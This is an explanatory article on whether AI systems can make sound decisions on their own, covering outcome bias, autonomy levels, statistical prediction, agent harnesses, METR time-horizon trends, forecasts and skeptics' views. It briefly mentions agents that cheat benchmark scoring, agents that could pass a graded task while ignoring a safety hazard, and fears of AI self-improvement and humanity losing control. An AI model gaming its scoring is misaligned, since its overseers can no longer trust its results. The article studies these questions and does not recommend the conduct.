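# Whether AI systems can come to make sound decisions on their own

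## What a sound independent decision is

An artificial intelligence (AI) system makes a decision on its own when it picks an action and carries it out without waiting for a person's approval. Thermostats and autopilots have long acted this way when they switch on the heating or correct an aircraft's course. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have widened the range of work that people can hand over. With the right software around them, they can read a customer's complaint, search a company's records, write and run a program, or send a payment.

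People disagree about how far to trust AI systems to make decisions on their own. Some expect the systems' remaining weaknesses to disappear within a few years, and don't think a machine needs feelings to decide well. Others think the systems' reasoning and planning are still too unreliable, or that the systems lack something good judgement needs. Part of the disagreement arises because people can mean very different things by a "good" decision and by making it "alone".

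### The choice and the luck

A decision is sound when it is a good choice for its purpose, given what the decider could have known at the time. Good or bad luck afterwards does not change whether it was sound. Because the standard includes what the decider could have found out, an assistant that books a hotel without opening the traveller's calendar, when it could easily have done so, has decided badly even if the dates happen to fit.

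People who accept this standard still find it hard to apply. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes him pain and keeps him from work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If 70 is the life expectancy of those who survive the operation, having it gives him an average of 13.8 more years (92% of 15), compared with ten without it. The physician decides to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded. When they read elsewhere in the questionnaire that the man had died, they gave it −0.05, even though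 the physician knew the same things in both versions.

Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and a preregistered analysis plan. They found the bias again, even among participants who had said that outcomes should not count.

Outcomes still provide some evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that people can reasonably think less of a decision after a bad result when they don't know what the decider knew, which is why governments set up inquiries after disasters. When similar decisions recur, people can also use the results to estimate the odds. And better decisions lead to better results on average, according to the Alliance for Decision Education's *Defining Decision Quality*. People can therefore learn little about the quality of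 an AI system's decisions from one disastrous purchase or one brilliant trade. They can learn much more from a record of what information the system had, or from a long run of comparable cases.

### Degrees of independence

An AI system's independence usually falls into one of four degrees. The system may only advise, leaving a person to decide and act. It may prepare an action and carry it out after a person approves. It may announce an action and proceed unless somebody objects in time. Or it may act alone, and people find out afterwards, if at all.

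An independent decision is one that the system makes and carries out without a person approving it first. A decision therefore still counts as independent if a person could have vetoed it. A person can stop the action under either an approval rule or a veto rule, but if that person is asleep or busy, the action goes ahead only under the veto rule.

Engineers have drawn up scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank made for remote-controlled undersea vehicles to the levels the car industry uses for self-driving. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything, a consultant gives opinions while the agent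 leads, an approver hears from the agent only in certain risky situations, and an observer can only watch.

The approver level shows why it is better to describe individual decisions, rather than whole systems, as independent. An agent at that level might issue a £20 refund without asking anyone but need a person's approval for a £2,000 refund, so only the smaller refund is its independent decision.

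*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers use the term, describes a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become available as general capability grows. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action, while a much weaker one can run unsupervised if its job is simple and well defined. Their example of the weaker kind is an agent that can use only a calculator and works through sums in the background all day. The two views are compatible, because ability limits how much independence is wise and the developer still chooses how much to give. *Defining AI Agents* also observes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, but this may only reflect their owners' caution, so it does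 not alone show that the agents would decide badly if they were fully autonomous.

### The parts of a decision

Suppose the manager of a block of flats sees a damp patch on a ceiling. She has to notice that it is more than an old stain. She has to frame the problem by working out whether it is a matter for a plumber, a roofer or the insurer, and what her options are. She predicts what will happen if she leaves it until Monday, and weighs the price of a weekend call-out against the risk that the ceiling comes down. Then she acts by ringing the plumber. Afterwards she checks whether the patch has dried, or hands the problem to a structural engineer if it turns out to be beyond her.

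Business schools teach a similar breakdown. McCombs School of Business' *Decision Quality* lists a correct frame, feasible alternatives, reliable information, clear values, sound reasoning and commitment to action. The list starts after the problem has been identified and ends at commitment. That is reasonable for a committee, because someone has called the meeting and someone will deal with the aftermath. A machine that works alone has to notice problems and check outcomes itself, so those steps belong on the list too.

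Handing control to a human is itself a decision, and an unusual one because the system has to judge its own limits. It would be useless if it handed over every case and dangerous if it never did. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) sets out a scale on which an agent at one middle level has full autonomy in some conditions and decides for itself when to give control back to a human.

### When a simple formula is enough

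Predicting, one of the parts of a decision, can take very little intelligence. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether experts who study each case forecast people's behaviour better than formulas do. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies comparing the two, depending on how strictly one chose them. According to passages quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula did about as well as the expert or better in all but one. Meehl admitted that the range was narrow, since nearly all the studies predicted success in education or training, return to crime, or recovery from a severe mental illness.

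One of them, by the psychologist Sarbin, followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk took each student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test, and put them into an equation derived from an earlier class. Counsellors, most with doctorates, made their own forecasts using the same two numbers plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. The clerk's forecasts correlated with the students' first grades at 0.45 for one sex and 0.70 for the other, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The counsellors' forecasts correlated at 0.35 and 0.69. The clerk had exercised no judgement, yet the difference between the two sets of forecasts was not statistically significant.

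In another study Meehl reviewed, Melton compared how well 14 counsellors and a formula predicted the grades of 543 students. Counsellors who saw the formula's forecast before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula alone. The result was only borderline significant, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that human approval always makes a machine safer.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, went further and asked whether the formula even had to be a good one. The formulas in question are weighted sums:

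score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃

Each z is one fact about a person, expressed as a distance above or below the average so that test scores and grades share a scale, and each w is the weight given to that fact. A "proper" model has the weights that best fit the results in past data. Dawes tried "improper" models, including some in which every weight was the same.

At the University of Oregon, Dawes used three facts to predict how teachers would later rate 111 graduate students: an entrance test, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Fitted weights gave a correlation of 0.38 when tested on new cases, and equal weights gave 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings gave 0.19, but that figure is based on only 23 students because the committee had changed its rating scale. It would be weak evidence on its own, but Dawes set it beside four other comparisons. Researchers also used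 random models, in which they fixed only the direction of each weight and chose its size at random.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades of Illinois students (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades of Illinois students (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
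| Later teachers' ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The weights matter little because, as long as every fact counts in the right direction, most sensible weightings put people in nearly the same order. Suppose X and Y are unrelated facts that vary equally, and one person scores candidates by X + 2Y while another uses 2X + Y. They seem to disagree sharply about what is important, yet their scores correlate at 0.80.

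The human still has the important job of choosing the facts and knowing whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely. Dawes describes a study in which doctors could identify the relevant facts but not combine them. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features, and then rated the overall severity. These ratings had no relation to how long the patients lived, but the recorded features did predict survival once a statistical model combined them.

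Later reviews support Meehl's conclusion. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports figures from two of them. A 2000 review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 predictions. Mechanical methods beat experts by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% came out about even, and 10% favoured the expert.

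The formulas were still not accurate in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.48 leaves more than three quarters of the variation in the Oregon ratings unexplained. But the formulas were more accurate than the people whose job was to make these judgments, and a clerk could have calculated any of them with pencil and paper.

### The broken leg

Recht, a computer scientist, thinks that the experts lose almost by definition, and the argument is short. A forecaster has to give each person a probability p that some event will happen, using only a fixed set of recorded facts, x. People with the same recorded facts must then get the same forecast. Write q for the share of them to whom the event does happen. A common way to score forecasts, the Brier score, takes the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and lower is better. The average score within the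 group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is smallest when p = q. The best possible forecast is the group's own rate, and nobody who works from the same facts can beat it on average. Other reasonable scoring rules lead to other best answers in some cases, but always to one that depends only on that rate.

The proof sets an upper limit on how well experts and formulas can perform, but only studies like Meehl's can show how far below that limit they fall in practice. Formulas also go out of date. Recht notes that hospitals may keep using a risk score for decades, although it stops working within a few years.

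The contest only covers cases with a short list of possible outcomes, facts in a form that a machine can read, and a judge who cares only about averages. Meehl knew this, and illustrated it with an invented Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. The formula therefore gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But Glotz has just broken a leg, and anyone who knows that will put the chance near zero. The formula has no input for broken legs, and nobody thought to add one, because the list of things that might keep a man from the cinema has no end.

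Meehl did not think that this vindicated the experts. People who claim to spot exceptions can record their claims, and a statistician can count how often they were right. Many supposed broken legs turn out not to be real exceptions. This reply works well for predictions that recur often, but less well for open-ended decisions, where the options are not on a list, the important fact may be of a new type, and there are few earlier cases to count. Meehl considered expert judgement indispensable for open-ended questions.

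Language models have moved this boundary. In 1954 somebody had to turn the broken leg into a number before a machine could use it, but now a model can read the email in which Glotz complains about the plaster cast. Recht likewise observes that machines can read more and more of what is in medical records. How a system uses such a fact depends on how developers built and trained it.

### From language model to agent

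A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then train it on good answers and on people's ratings of answers, which makes it useful as an assistant.

Developers turn a language model into a reasoning model by adding reinforcement learning. The model gets a problem, writes out intermediate steps and gives an answer. A program scores the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make steps like those that led to high scores more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to break problems into pieces, go back when an approach fails, and test its results. These habits become common because they raise the score, so developers don't have to program them in.

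An agent is a model running in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and memory and carries out the actions. For example, suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund £40 for a leaking kettle ordered five weeks ago, and mentions in passing that the wall socket has gone brown. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery.

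The harness puts the message, the refund policy and a list of available tools in the model's input. The model writes its reasoning and then a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order. The model cannot access the database directly, so the harness runs the search and adds the result to the input. The kettle arrived 28 days ago, which is within the limit, although the order date alone would have suggested it was too late. On the next turn, the model requests the customer's history, which shows one earlier claim in six years.

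The model can now predict the outcomes of paying and refusing, and weigh them. Suppose the claim is 95% likely to be honest, paying a false claim costs the shop £40, and refusing an honest one costs £100 in lost custom. The expected loss is 0.05 × £40 = £2 from paying and 0.95 × £100 = £95 from refusing, so the model requests the payment. An agent may never write out this calculation, but a sound choice has to agree with it.

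The harness can then show the request to a clerk as a suggestion, hold it until the clerk approves, wait an hour for a veto, or pay at once. The model and its reasoning are the same in all four cases. After the payment, the agent can read the payment record to check that it sent £40, only once, to the right person.

The refund was sound even if the customer was lying, but paying without looking up the order would have been unsound, even if the customer was honest. The brown socket is the equivalent of the broken leg in this example. A scorched socket is a fire risk, so the customer needs a warning at once and the shop's safety staff need to hear about the kettle. A formula with inputs only for price, date and past claims could not have detected this risk. The agent has the description of the socket, but it may still process the refund correctly and close the case without warning anyone.

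### What the proofs leave open

By December 2026, AI models had proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. People often describe AI as "not yet very intelligent", but that is out of date as a general statement about the best systems.

Their abilities are uneven, however, and the way developers train them is one reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning works best where scoring is easy and certain. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a model can practise on mathematics almost without limit. No comparable check exists for the refund decision. Scoring it would require knowing what the agent could have found out, what the shop really wants, and what happened to the customer, and some of that becomes known only months later, if ever.

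A conjecture is also an unusually well-defined problem. Someone else has already noticed it and framed it exactly, and its statement contains everything that defines success, so no outside detail can change what counts as an answer. Proving it still takes good judgement in some respects, such as searching at length, choosing between approaches and abandoning dead ends. But these lie mostly in the middle of a decision. A proof doesn't show whether the same systems would notice that a routine case has stopped being routine, frame a messy problem as its owner would, predict well where no program can check the answer, or stop to bring in a person at the right moment.

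## The case that the gap will close soon

People who expect AI systems to make sound decisions alone within a few years usually accept that the systems are uneven today, but they expect the weak areas to improve. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score has made models very good at mathematics and coding, and these people see no sign that the gains are ending. Agents built on those models finish longer and longer jobs. Some of those jobs are AI research, so each generation of models helps developers build the next one sooner. Most people who made numerical forecasts of AI progress guessed too low, which is a reason to distrust the sense that all this is far-fetched.

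Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance by 2030 of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most tasks. The argument relied on four sources of progress continuing through 2028: more training on text, more reinforcement learning, more time for models to reason before they answer, and better harnesses for agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reported in October that all four were still working.

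The companies that build the models also expect rapid progress. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the whole industry on 12 September 2026 to slow down the improvement of its models so that safety work could catch up. His request suggests that he did not expect progress to stall. In November, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*.

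Several of the people who expect fast progress are frightened by it. Their forecasts are also mostly about capability, and getting from capability to sound independent decisions takes a further step. The size of that step depends on what the measurements behind the forecasts cover.

### Measuring work by its length

The best-known measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a stated probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

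METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, though for some tasks it has to rely on an estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring.

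Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In outline, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

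The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figures from December 2025 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points put β at about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cut the odds of success by a third. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That is far outside the range METR measured and should not be taken literally, but it shows that a five-hour horizon at 50% does not mean five hours of dependable work. METR says it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, to measure a 99% horizon properly. It expects that horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others.

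A model can succeed consistently on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

### What the trend predicts

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, an early 2026 update with more tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023, with a 95% range of 107 to 161, and 89 days for models since 2024. METR's first set of tasks gave longer doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so some of this speed comes from the choice of tasks.

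*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, more doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that would take 498 days, until June 2027.

The same calculation works for other targets. Todd reports that the best 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, which is the starting point for the middle column below. In the last column, a working year is 2,000 hours.

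| Doubling time | 50% horizon of a working month | 80% horizon of a working month | 50% horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | September 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | May 2029 | January 2030 |

The choice of doubling time shifts the projected date for tasks that take a working month by about a year, and the date for tasks that take a working year by more than two years. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds another eight to fifteen months. An error in the starting point matters less, since halving the starting horizon would delay every date by only one doubling time.

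Some forecasters expect the doublings to speed up. If the first took 131 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, models would reach the working year in January 2028 instead of September. When METR tested a faster-than-exponential curve on models up to March 2025, a plain exponential fitted much better, so any case for a speed-up has to rest on later evidence.

All of these dates lie beyond what METR's 2026 task set could measure. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the new estimate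 of 320 minutes had a 95% range of 170 to 729 minutes.

METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The round included much longer and more open-ended tasks than before, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

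### AI that speeds up AI research

The later evidence for a speed-up comes mainly from inside Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's researchers studied the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

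The estimate rests partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, the company would have moved at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI, and AI added the other 0.8.

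The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work.

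ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the full statement of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. People at Anthropic say most of the gain came from researchers using models as assistants. McCandlish also noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could speed up further.

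Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also said the index may exaggerate the real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look bigger than it was.

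Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number for their own work, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them, on average, around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, with good reason. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed afterwards that they had been 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but people may be no better at judging how much time a tool has saved them.

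OpenAI's figures point to a smaller acceleration. On the company's internal version of a similar index, progress since August 2025 has run at 16.4 points a year, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimated for the period since late 2024. Both figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the technology site iXBT. The periods overlap and the indexes differ, so the comparison with Anthropic is rough, but it would be premature to assume that every laboratory has doubled its speed.

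### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd's October article scores 18 months of predictions about AI, including the author's own. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. When one of them said something would happen "in six months", six to eighteen months was a good estimate.

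| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Best 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
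| AI solves an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

The mathematics forecast, made in December 2024 by researchers who had all published at leading AI conferences, seems to have been off by almost three decades. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project that many readers considered extreme, did much better. By Todd's account, events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

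Forecasters have sometimes been closer, though. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The one large error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. These forecasts also tended to be too low, but most of the errors were modest.

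Most forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and sales, but they correctly expected it to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and made more accurate forecasts after accepting that it had. If others have adjusted in the same way, today's forecasts may no longer be too low.

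### From software tasks to decisions

None of this evidence directly measures sound decisions, and METR acknowledges the limits of its horizon measure. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the work against clear criteria. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations and knowledge that nobody has written down, so METR compares an agent to a new hire or a freelancer with little background. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it graded their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

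These limits apply to particular parts of a decision. Somebody else has already noticed and framed the problem, as with a mathematical conjecture. The horizon also counts a harmless failure the same as a ruinous one. In a task based on the kettle refund, the agent would have to decide whether the refund was due, and a program would compare its answer with the shop's policy. An agent that ignored the scorched socket could get full marks.

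When METR tested judgement more directly in November 2026, the models did poorly. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The results on open-ended work did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests.

Agents also do worse on real jobs than on METR's software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

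Both sides can use these figures. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is far messier than the benchmarks and that the gap between them is growing. In October the agents still failed more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, although METR had credited a model from February with a 12-hour horizon. Naam also finds that the length of task agents inside OpenAI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at those success rates had more than doubled in seven months, which is no slower than METR's long-run trend. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved, which could distort the measured growth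 in either direction.

METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Someone who expects the gap to close soon would see these differences as a delay rather than a barrier. If agents' horizon for some type of decision is 1,000 times shorter than for software, reaching today's software level would take about ten doublings. That is 2.4 years if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 3.6 years if it doubles every 131 days, or 5.4 years if it doubles every 196 days.

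This calculation holds only if judgement improves at the same rate as performance on the tasks METR has timed. That is doubtful, because reinforcement learning has so little to score judgement by. Even the idea of a common rate is questionable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. A doubling in the length of software tasks that AI can complete might therefore come with a large gain in judgement or almost none.

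OpenAI's researchers told the company that they were still better than its models at choosing which ideas to pursue, and that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. One of them, who works on the early stage of training, was not at all certain that this advantage would last long. METR's test of evaluation design can't yet be used to predict this, because a score of zero gives no growth rate to extrapolate from.

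## The case that something important is still missing

People who doubt that AI systems' judgement will improve with their test scores disagree about what holds it back, so they expect different failures. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a kitchen shop so well that an insurer uses it for water damage claims. If Ilya Sutskever is right, it will make mistakes until its developers train it on insurance claims, because models transfer little of what they learn from one job to another. If Subbarao Kambhampati is right, the insurer can rely on it only where a separate program checks its decisions. Yann LeCun would expect it to misjudge what a slow leak does to a ceiling, and Gary Marcus would look for policy rules that it applies correctly to familiar sums but wrongly to unusual ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would keep people in charge of large claims, because the agent may do well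 on the average claim and still give different answers to the same claim on different days.

None of the six thinks it is impossible for machines to decide well. Sutskever and LeCun have each founded a company to build what they think is missing.

### Two students of programming

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and now runs a research company called Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". To generalise is to do well in situations unlike those encountered in training.

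He started from the puzzle that models get high scores on hard tests, then make mistakes that nobody with such scores should make. For example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises, fixes it and introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first. This cycle can repeat indefinitely.

Sutskever describes two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever compares models to the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find, generate variations and train models on all of them.

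The way developers choose training tasks may make this worse. They train a model to predict text using nearly all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning they have to decide what the model should practise. Sutskever suspects that they take ideas from the published tests because they want good scores on release day. If the practice tasks resemble the tests and the skills don't carry over to other tasks, the scores will overstate how well the model can do those other tasks.

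People learn from far fewer words than AI models do. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day will take in about 210 million words by age 18. A model trained on 20 trillion words and word fragments has received roughly 100,000 times as many.

How much this matters depends partly on what one counts as data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that language models can get more out of a body of text by going through it four times. People go back over their experience too. But a commenter objected that someone replaying yesterday isn't taking in anything new at the time, so the replay replaces fresh data rather than adding to it. The same commenter still considered the roughly 40 million games that the chess program AlphaZero played against itself an important fact about how it works.

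Evolution might also explain part of the gap. Sutskever accepts that it does for sight and movement, and thinks it helps to explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But it is a poor explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning.

Sutskever thinks that part of what is missing is a value function, an estimate made partway through a task of how well it is going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that emotions help to shape this sense in people. But he told Patel that a model can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly,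 and that poor generalisation is the more basic problem. He has ideas about how to fix it but declined to describe them, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

If he is right, more training of the present kind will keep raising scores on whatever developers train for, but results elsewhere will be disappointing. He doubts that making everything a hundred times bigger would transform what models can do. It would be evidence against his view if a model that practised only on mathematics and code became much better at handling complaints, or if a model picked up an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of ordinary feedback, as a new employee does.

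Dario Amodei gave the optimists' reply in *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 conversation with Patel. He agrees that models need far more data than people and calls this a puzzle, but guesses that the difference probably doesn't matter. He bases this on OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 was trained mostly on fiction and was poor at predicting other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to do things that nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model could roughly continue the pattern, as if it had fitted a line to them. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to go the same way as developers move from contest problems to many kinds of work.

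He also thinks the comparison with a single human life is unfair. A model starts from random numbers, while a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already organised, so training has to cover some of what evolution did as well as some of what a child learns. Once trained, a model can take in around a million words and pieces of words at once and adapt to what they contain.

Patel pressed Amodei on why, if models will soon learn on the job, companies pay for practice tasks that teach models to use particular programs such as Slack. Amodei answered that the tasks are meant to provide variety, not to cover every skill. That is a reasonable answer, but the tasks would also be worth buying if skills did not spread and developers had to teach them one at a time, so their existence doesn't show whether skills spread. Amodei said that Anthropic already saw substantial improvement spreading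 from tasks that a program can verify to tasks that it can't, though he gave no figures. He put the chance of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years at 90%, and his remaining doubt was mostly about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Most decisions that managers make are also hard to verify.

Sutskever's plans grew during 2026, but his argument seems not to have changed. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it was investing in SSI and that its chips would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI now had "research that is worthy of scaling up". He had always said that new ideas need computers too, and he wants to scale up his own method, not return to a belief in size alone. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that he described the research as concerning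 overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an investor's claim that a first model was days away and rumours that it would keep learning as it read, but no release appears to have followed.

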